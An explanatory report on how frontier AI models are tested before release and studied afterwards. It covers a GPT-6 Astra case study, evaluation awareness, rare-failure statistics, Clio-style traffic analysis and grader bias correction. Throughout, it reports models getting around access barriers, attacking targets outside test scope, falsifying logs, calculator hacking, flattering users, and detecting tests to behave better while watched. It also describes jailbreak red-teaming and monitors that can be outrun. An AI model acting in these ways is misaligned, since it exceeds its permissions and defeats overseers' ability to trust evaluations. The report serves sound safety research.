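# Safety research on frontier AI models after release, and how it complements testing before release

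## What is tested before a model is released, and what is studied afterwards?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models test them before release and keep studying them afterwards. *Release* means making a model available to people outside the company that made it. *Deployment* means using a model for real work, inside or outside the company, so it often starts before release. A *pre-release evaluation* is any test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release. *Post-deployment safety research* is the systematic study of how a model behaves and fails in real work, and of *misuse*, which is the deliberate use of a model to do harm.

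One practical reason to test early is that teams without good tests discover problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after deployment crucial because AI systems are variable and hard to predict. Monitoring practice is still unsettled. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature, and NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for guidance on basic methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

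### One model, from training to daily use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and documented the surrounding weeks in enough detail for the model to serve as an example. Developers first train a model of this kind on large datasets for a long time, then shape its behaviour in *post-training*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's post-training starts with ideal answers written by people or existing models. The model then writes its own answers, and reward signals push it towards those that are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. Astra also learned to write out a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts.

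OpenAI's staff used Astra as a coding *agent* before its public release. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code or using websites. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation that could delay even this internal use. It tested whether the model stays within what its developers and users intend. OpenAI then restricted access for a period before making the model more widely available inside the company, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An automated monitor covered all the work in which Astra used tools, and it could page a human to stop a run.

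Tests of Astra's hacking ability slowed its release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protections. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. Outside organisations also ran tests. On release day, OpenAI published the results in a *system card*, the public report that accompanies a new model.

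OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of alpha testers first and to a wider set of vetted defenders later. In 2025, OpenAI said it used A/B tests for ordinary ChatGPT updates. A small number of users receive the new version, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use with those for the old version. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the update to everyone. It then monitors early usage and can withdraw the update if something is wrong.

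### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold

Pre-release evaluations differ in what they measure, and a good score on one kind says little about the others.

Capability tests look for the upper limit of what a model can do. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends running them before safety guardrails are added, with whatever extra training and tools a realistic attacker might have. These tests usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. One of the benchmarks used for Astra was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that some of the flaws might have appeared in its training data. In one task, Astra failed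 to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

*Uplift studies* use controlled trials to measure how much a model helps a person, which benchmarks don't show. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, one group uses a model while attempting steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen, and another group attempts the same steps with only web search. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the added risk.

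Testers also measure what a model tends to do, which capability scores do not show. A model that could break into a server may never try it unasked, or may try it whenever a task gets difficult. To find out, testers construct a situation with an opportunity to misbehave and count how often the model takes it. In one such test, the model is doing office work and has just met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in 19%. In a broader set of simulated workplaces, with email, sales software and deliberately ambiguous instructions, OpenAI recorded unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 18.8% of runs for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. The figures fell to 8.0% and 3.0% when OpenAI added written rules on when to ask for the user's approval, which is the normal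 setting for users.

Results like these depend heavily on how testers set up the scenario. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra hard simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs with a more explicit prohibition. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called *evaluation awareness*, may also change its behaviour. Partly for this reason, Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had three days with a near-final Astra, judged its low counts of misbehaviour to be weak evidence either way.

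Safeguard evaluations cover both a model's trained refusals and the protections around it, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers or limits on who gets access. Much of this work is *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or help with harm. A red-teamer might look for a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, or hide instructions in a web page to see whether an agent obeys them. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had automated attackers write those prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. The results from four private red-teaming firms may be stronger evidence. They had a view of the safeguards that ordinary customers do not get, and none found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity.

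Developers may test for a behaviour before release without letting a bad result stop the release. In spring 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress. After it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that flattered users, OpenAI committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to hold back a launch. Astra's gate before internal use suggests that by 2026 at least one company had extended this idea beyond public launches.

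### What can be observed only in use

Once people are using a model, researchers can study its *production traffic*, the conversations and tasks it handles for users. A *transcript* is the written record of one conversation or one agent's run. There are too many transcripts for people to read them all, so researchers often use a *grader*, an AI model that reads transcripts and labels them for a given kind of failure.

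Traffic shows the requests people actually make, which testers have to guess at before release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that some 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by spring 2025, and that many had begun to ask it deeply personal questions. OpenAI had seen less of this use a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus of its safety work. A test set written that year would have given it too little weight.

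Researchers can also use traffic to measure how often a failure occurs, its *prevalence*, usually given per 100,000 responses. Most pre-release evaluations cannot measure this and are not meant to. OpenAI fills several of its test sets with cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Such cases are useful for comparing two models, since easy cases would show no difference. But the 19% above does not mean that Astra dodges restrictions 19% of the time in ordinary use.

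*Deployment simulation* means replaying earlier users' conversations, with an unreleased model giving the responses, to forecast how often it will fail in real use. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's responses (about 63 per 100,000) and 73 of Sol's (about 135 per 100,000) for serious misbehaviour, meaning behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to. However, employees' coding tasks differ from the public's, and OpenAI advises against reading the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

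The consequences of a model's behavior are the hardest thing to observe. A simulated purchase in a test costs nobody money. In real use, the harm depends on whether a person acts on bad medical advice, or whether the files an agent deletes have a backup. Even production traffic shows only part of this, because a transcript ends with the last message and doesn't include what the person did next. This is one reason to want field studies and incident reports alongside the companies' logs.

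Live monitoring overlaps with this research, but its purpose is to interrupt individual runs. OpenAI's monitor on Astra's public traffic checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a conversation. It operates while the agent is acting, so OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Researchers study many runs, including ones that no monitor flagged, to learn what kinds of failure exist and how common they are.

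### The comparison with drug safety

Medicine has long divided its safety work in a similar way. A new drug goes through trials of increasing size, typically 20 to 100 people, then 100 to 300, then 300 to 3,000. Researchers normally exclude people who have other illnesses. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case in a trial where 3,000 people take the drug is about 26%. A side effect that occurs only in people with a certain kidney disease won't appear at all if the trial excluded them.

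Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after they approve a drug. One source is *spontaneous reports*, which doctors and patients submit when they suspect a reaction, through the MedWatch system in the United States or the Yellow Card scheme in Britain. These reports can reveal problems nobody was looking for. But they depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it, and they leave out people who took the drug without incident, so they can't be used to reliably estimate how often a reaction occurs. In *active surveillance*, regulators search for problems themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system, for example, searches health records and billing data collected for other purposes, which cover patients whether or not they complained.

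Drug safety monitoring after approval has fairly close counterparts in AI. A thumbs-down or a user's complaint is a spontaneous report, with the same weaknesses, and running a grader over a random sample of production traffic is a form of active surveillance. The comparison is limited, partly because a model in a product often changes within weeks, while a drug keeps its formula after approval.

### Why "before" and "after" overlap

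Those changes are one reason no single date separates testing from use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, in roughly its first year, and each involved new post-training and a new round of evaluation. OpenAI also kept expanding Astra's system card after release. On 22 September 2026 it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card and corrected some of Astra's health scores after finding a misconfigured test. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A new product can need new tests even if the underlying model hasn't changed, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard evaluations whenever a model gains a tool or becomes part of a larger system.

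Limited access also makes the release date less clear. Anthropic reports that customers with early access to Claude Fable 5 ran their own tests on it, so some outsiders were using the model while Anthropic was gathering first impressions. Anthropic released a later version of the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users, so that form has not been released to most of the public.

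Internal use also matters, because a capable agent can do damage before it is released, including during a test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026 after agents working on one of its hacking evaluations compromised a third party's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI applied the lessons to it. The monitor on Astra's public traffic is modelled on the one OpenAI first ran on its own staff's work.

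Much of the material for testing a new model comes from people's use of earlier ones. OpenAI checks factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models flagged an error, with identifying details removed. It also draws its hardest safety prompts from production traffic.

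## Why can tests before release miss what happens in real use?

Careful testing before release can still miss failures, for four reasons. Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test of ordinary size. Test prompts often differ from what people usually ask. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. After release, the tools, the users and sometimes the model itself change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured several of these effects on OpenAI's own models and traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026).

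Tests before release can miss problems for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A larger test helps when a problem is rare, for example, but adding more unrealistic prompts would teach the developer very little.

### Rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, and testers run *n* conversations that resemble real use. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

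1 − (1 − p)^n

The 26% chance in the drug-trial example comes from this formula.

Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of revealing it at least once. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would occur about ten times a day.

Testers can also use the formula to work out how high the failure rate could be despite a clean result. Suppose *n* conversations produce no failures. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with this result satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because a clean result would then occur 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a clean test of 1 million conversations, the true rate could still be 3 in a million,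 or 300 failures a day in the same service. Testers would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-10-million failure.

Most test sets are too small to reliably catch rare failures. The traditional ones in the OpenAI study ranged from 360 transcripts to about 10,000, and even 10,000 results with no failures can't rule out a rate of 30 failures per 100,000. Many real failures are rarer than that. In production, OpenAI's graders found disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. A random sample of 10,000 responses would contain no such case about 69% of the time.

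A new kind of failure may also go unnoticed if it appears only once. When Williams and colleagues searched production traffic for unknown kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed their automated audit would reliably find only those that appeared at least ten times. The audit covered about 700,000 responses, so, allowing for chance, it could rule out only new failures more common than about 2.9 per 100,000.

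However, a failure that is rare overall may be common in particular circumstances. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure happens only when a user describes a certain medical emergency. If one conversation in 100,000 describes that emergency, and the model fails in one in 100 of those, 300 test conversations about it have a 95% chance of exposing the failure. This is the best argument for concentrating tests on dangerous situations, though doing so works only if the testers know which situations are dangerous.

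### Prompts chosen to be hard

Test sets built from hard cases are meant for comparing models, not for measuring how often a problem occurs. Even then, a model that does better than another on the hard cases may not do better in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues compared results on one such collection, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", with production traffic across three successive model updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content in production rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The Challenging Prompts results correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 7.

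Three of the six misses involved extremist content. None of the four models produced any on the test prompts, but their rates in production ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses. Two more involved disallowed content about violent wrongdoing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of such content in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses, but the failure rate on the test prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

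Thirteen cases from one company is a small sample, and the production figures exclude business customers and coding agents. Still, the result makes sense, because prompts that made earlier models fail reflect those models' weaknesses, and a new model may have lost some of these and gained others.

Testers also can't choose prompts for a failure that nobody has thought of. GPT-5.1 developed a habit that would have been hard to anticipate, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The GPT-4o update that flattered users also passed the tests that could have blocked its release.

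### Models that recognise tests

Another drawback of artificial prompts is that they look like tests. To find out how recognisable they are, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, deployment simulations and six groups of traditional tests, then applied three measures.

For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. The other two used monitors that read the model's chain of thought. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other looked for *metagaming*, the broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

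| Material | Transcripts (approximate) | Detector called it a test | Model mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 224,000 to 300,000 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests (chances to deceive or act covertly) | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests (chances to score well by cheating) | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
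| SWE-Bench (coding) | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 809 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of its mistakes on production traffic involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

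These results show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a traditional test when asked, but not that it did so unprompted while working. In the scheming tests, the detector identified virtually every transcript as a test, but the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them. Recognising a test also need not change the model's behaviour. For example, the AIME problems come from a mathematics competition, and noticing this is unlikely to change how a model solves them.

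Researchers can only establish that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by varying that awareness while keeping the task the same. Williams and colleagues did not do this. They found that awareness seemed to influence the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, but this finding relies on a judgement about the model's written reasoning, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

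In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that covers similar experiments at Apollo Research and elsewhere, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert misbehaviour and adding awareness reduced it. In one of Hobbhahn's examples, Anthropic researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

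A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

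*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the largest direct comparison of tests with real use, studied agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models it examined made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable production situations, whereas the evidence above suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose shifted performance in opposite directions.

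A model's behaviour in a test may therefore depend on what it thinks the test rewards. In earlier work, OpenAI and Apollo Research describe how a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. Such a model would look worse in the test than in ordinary work, while a model that guesses the test's purpose correctly might look better. Developers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness simply by adding a safety margin to their results.

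Metagaming can also grow without anyone training for it. During a stage of training aimed only at improving capabilities, the share of alignment-test transcripts in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The chain of thought may also become a poorer guide to whether a model is metagaming. In one test that gave o3 a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that stage and the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down.

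In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the finding came from the lab Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

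OpenAI's most recent statement on the subject, *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), discusses evaluation awareness as part of the wider problem of whether results from fixed tests hold outside them. According to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and that a model that notices may give the answers evaluators expect. OpenAI combines its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulation, and audits in which AI agents look for misbehaviour.

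### Conditions that change after release

Even a representative test that no model could recognise would reflect only the conditions at the time. Williams and colleagues list several things that can change afterwards, including applications, world events, seasonal habits and the tools other companies connect to the model. They warn that their results come from ordinary ChatGPT use and so provide little evidence about what happens when a model gains a major new ability to act.

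Their data also suggest that behaviour can change a lot while the model stays the same. The rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes in how people used the models may not fully explain this, because OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

Memory and long relationships change the conditions more gradually. A model that stores notes about a user will eventually answer using months of personal history, which a tester would find hard to invent. Users also adapt, for instance by learning which wording avoids a refusal. OpenAI's simulations regenerate only the next response in a conversation, so they can't capture how the user would have reacted to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. This is some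 evidence that long interactions matter less than expected, but OpenAI's graders labelled only the final response in each conversation, and a user's dependence on the model that builds up over weeks might not show in any single reply.

The most far-reaching change would be a model that keeps learning while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how this differs from memory. Developers today freeze a model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, before they test and release it. Memory only adds text for the model to read, which people can delete. With *continual learning*, the weights themselves would change in response to users, and nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from them.

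The essay illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when testers ask. After release, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. The assistant learns that giving in after an objection usually satisfies people. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though no one has attacked it, and the original test result no longer describes it. Continuous testing would create a new problem, because the assistant might also learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

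In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay described continual learning at scale in frontier models as still some way off. For now, a company can know that the weights it released are the ones it tested, though little about how they are used stays fixed.

### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

If developers can't foresee the conditions of use, they can expose a model to them in stages, which OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company first contains a new model in isolated test environments, then deploys it internally under close monitoring, and finally deploys it to the public with protections against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

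In an account of its work on long-running agents, OpenAI argues that a useful test should resemble real tasks in variety and length. A developer learns what those tasks look like by watching a model do them. It therefore makes sense to start using a model where its mistakes do limited damage, turn its failures into new tests, and widen access once it passes them.

OpenAI reports that it paused internal deployment of a long-running model after a series of incidents and built tests from the failures it had observed. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is encouraging, but OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and other safeguards during the pause, so it is hard to say how much the new tests contributed.

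If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and a company needs a week to notice and fix it, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 70 failures in that week. If the company had released the model to only 1% of its users, the expected number would be 0.7.

A short trial could easily end without a failure. By the same arithmetic, the first one would take ten days to appear on average at 1% of traffic. Early users may also be unrepresentative, especially if they are the company's own staff. And the approach is unsuitable for irreversible harms, because the company cannot tolerate even the first few failures.

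### What better testing can fix

The obvious reply to all this is that developers should build better tests. For some of the causes, that is largely right.

Unrepresentative prompts are probably the easiest problem to fix. Instead of writing prompts or choosing hard ones, a developer can replay a random sample of real conversations with the new model, and keep the hard prompts for stress-testing. This method, called deployment simulation, requires conversations with a model that has already been released, and the first product of a new kind has none to draw on.

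Replayed conversations also largely solve the problem of recognisable tests. GPT-5.2's detector labelled 5.12% of simulated deployments as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. Realistic simulations are harder to build for agents, because they must also imitate the files and websites the agents use. But when OpenAI simulated coding runs with enough information about the original task, a detector based on GPT-5.4 did little better than chance at telling which of two runs was real.

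It is harder to verify that a realistic test produces realistic behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap between tests and production only because they had production data, and OpenAI has started tracking this gap directly. OpenAI also considers evidence from real use generally less vulnerable to evaluation awareness, though it acknowledges that outside evaluators usually can't get this evidence. Better tests can reduce the problem, but a developer needs evidence from after release to know whether they have.

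Whether tests before release catch a rare failure depends largely on how rare it is and whether testers can guess what triggers it. If they know the trigger, a few hundred well-chosen conversations may be enough to expose the failure. Williams and colleagues suggest combining targeted testing with random sampling, by testing risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the imbalance.

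If testers don't know what triggers a failure, they can only improve their chances of finding it by running more conversations. A one-in-10-million failure needs 30 million, about 23 times the 1.3 million that the OpenAI study analysed across four deployments. That may be affordable for short replies, but it would be far more expensive for agents, whose runs can involve hundreds of actions each. False alarms would also increase. A grader that wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000 would produce 300 false alarms alongside about three real failures. People could still check that many transcripts by hand, so finding one-in-10-million failures is perhaps feasible. For a one-in-a-billion failure, the same approach would take 3 billion conversations, and the failure would occur in real use long before a test found it.

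Of the reasons tests miss problems, changing conditions are the hardest for testing before release to address. A company can repeat its tests before it adds a tool or a memory feature, since it controls when those changes happen. It can also test the model with invented personal histories and imaginary tools. But it doesn't control what other companies connect to the model or what users discover, and it can study those changes only after they happen.

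## How do researchers find failures in millions of private conversations?

People send AI models millions of messages a day, many of them about their health, money or work, and most users would not want a company's staff to read them. So researchers have AI models do most of the reading. Some methods sort conversations into groups so that a person can notice something unexpected. Others use AI graders to count how often a particular failure occurs. Sorting works fairly well, but counting becomes very unreliable when the failure is rare.

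### Anthropic's Clio

The approach goes back to Clio, a tool that Anthropic made public in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Each answer is a *facet*. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
2. Another program converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k-means* then divides the conversations into groups, or *clusters*. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of *k* centre points, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
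3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, leaving out private details.
4. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

For example, one user in a public dataset asked for a caption for a video about small-business marketing. Clio put the request in a cluster about social media captions, within a broader cluster about digital marketing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

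Clio is useful for finding gaps in other safety systems because nobody has to tell it what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often Anthropic's existing safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two mostly agreed (the correlation was 0.71), but the clusters where they disagreed showed errors in the classifiers. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics.

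To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, with 18 categories, its accuracy was 84%. Some of that drop may be because Claude was reluctant to write convincing harmful conversations for the test. People also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors were omissions in summaries of long conversations that covered several subjects.

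These results mainly concern the topics of conversations, whereas safety researchers usually want to know how the model behaved. In the 2024 study, Claude's ratings of how concerning a conversation was agreed well with human ratings, but the comparison covered only those 200 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which nobody had validated.

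### How the method has changed since 2024

Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" in August 2026. Researchers now write their own questions for it, including multiple-choice ones whose answers the tool tallies. Anthropic (2026) also began sampling often enough to track hourly usage for its June Economic Index report, and added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced.

When people write their own questions, a badly worded one can sort conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic (2026) found this problem in a pilot in which three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations. These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions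 because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model reading them will name something even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic recommends offering a "nothing notable" option, or first using a separate classifier to pick out suspicious conversations. Cluster descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, so ordinary agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". This is partly deliberate, since Anthropic instructs the model to favour titles that describe harm clearly. That helps researchers find problems, but it makes the size of a cluster a poor measure of how common a problem is. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with multiple-choice classifiers and using clusters to see what each category contains.

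Clio was not designed to find one-off events. It discards clusters with too few conversations or users, mainly to protect privacy, so a single case of extreme misuse would not appear in its ordinary output.

### Looking for conversations that upset the user

OpenAI has tried a more targeted way of finding failures that nobody listed in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes the method, which relies on the idea that people often react when a model lets them down, even if they never say what went wrong. A grader reads past ChatGPT conversations and looks for ones where the user's mood worsens. It then considers whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and quotes its evidence. AI models group the diagnoses into themes. The failures found this way range from invented progress reports to code that deleted a user's data.

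Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This helps researchers decide where to look, but searching only those conversations could miss most violations. For example, if the user's mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would contain only about 10% of all violations.

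A user's mood may also worsen for reasons unrelated to bad behaviour by the model. A correct refusal might upset them, or they might get bad news halfway through the conversation. The grader has only the transcript, so its explanation is an informed guess.

Sheahan checked the method in two ways. First, the graders compared conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and their findings matched differences that users and OpenAI had already noticed. For instance, they found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. This is reassuring, but widely discussed differences are easier to find than an obscure failure.

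The second check used a test set of real conversations and red-teaming attempts, with problems deliberately overrepresented. Graders rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared their ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the experts' than o3's, and o3's were closer than those of o1, an older reasoning model. The ranking was the same for detection, which Sheahan measured with the *F1 score*. This combines *precision*, the share of the grader's flags that are right, with *recall*, the share of real failures that it flags:

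F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The improvement came from better recall. Sheahan concludes that o1, then only about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of audit.

The method's main weakness, which a better grader can't fix, is that it can miss harm that the user enjoys or doesn't notice. Flattery or encouragement of a bad plan may improve a user's mood, and a user who believes wrong medical advice won't be upset by it. Harm to other people is also easy to miss. In one case, ChatGPT helped write a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The grader flagged it only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls a "fortunate catch". There may also be no user mood to track when an agent works alone for hours.

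Evidence from social media also suggests that users' reactions are an incomplete guide to failures. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the measured share of Pinterest views going to rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Researchers therefore also need to grade random samples of conversations.

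### Why rare failures are hard to count

Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and a grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations. It will flag 9 of the 10 failures, but also about 100 of the 99,990 conversations without one. Counting its flags would therefore give a rate of about 109 per 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flags would be right.

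The same grader would look excellent on a test set in which half the conversations were failures, because 99.9% of its flags would be right. So high scores on a test set like Sheahan's, where problems are overrepresented, don't show that a grader can measure rare failures in production.

If researchers know how often the grader errs, they can correct the estimate. Let θ be the true failure rate, *r* the share of failures that the grader catches, and *f* the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. The reported rate *m* is then

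m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI graders. To estimate *r* and *f*, researchers need a calibration set of examples that both people and the grader have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the procedure and criticises the common practice of reporting the grader's raw rate without stating the uncertainty.

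The formula gives the true rate of 10 per 100,000 when researchers use the right values. The table shows the estimates it gives when they assume slightly wrong ones.

| Assumed share of failures caught | Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 10.0 |
| 80% | 0.10% | 11.3 |
| 100% | 0.10% | 9.0 |
| 90% | 0.09% | 21.1 |
| 90% | 0.11% | −1.1 |

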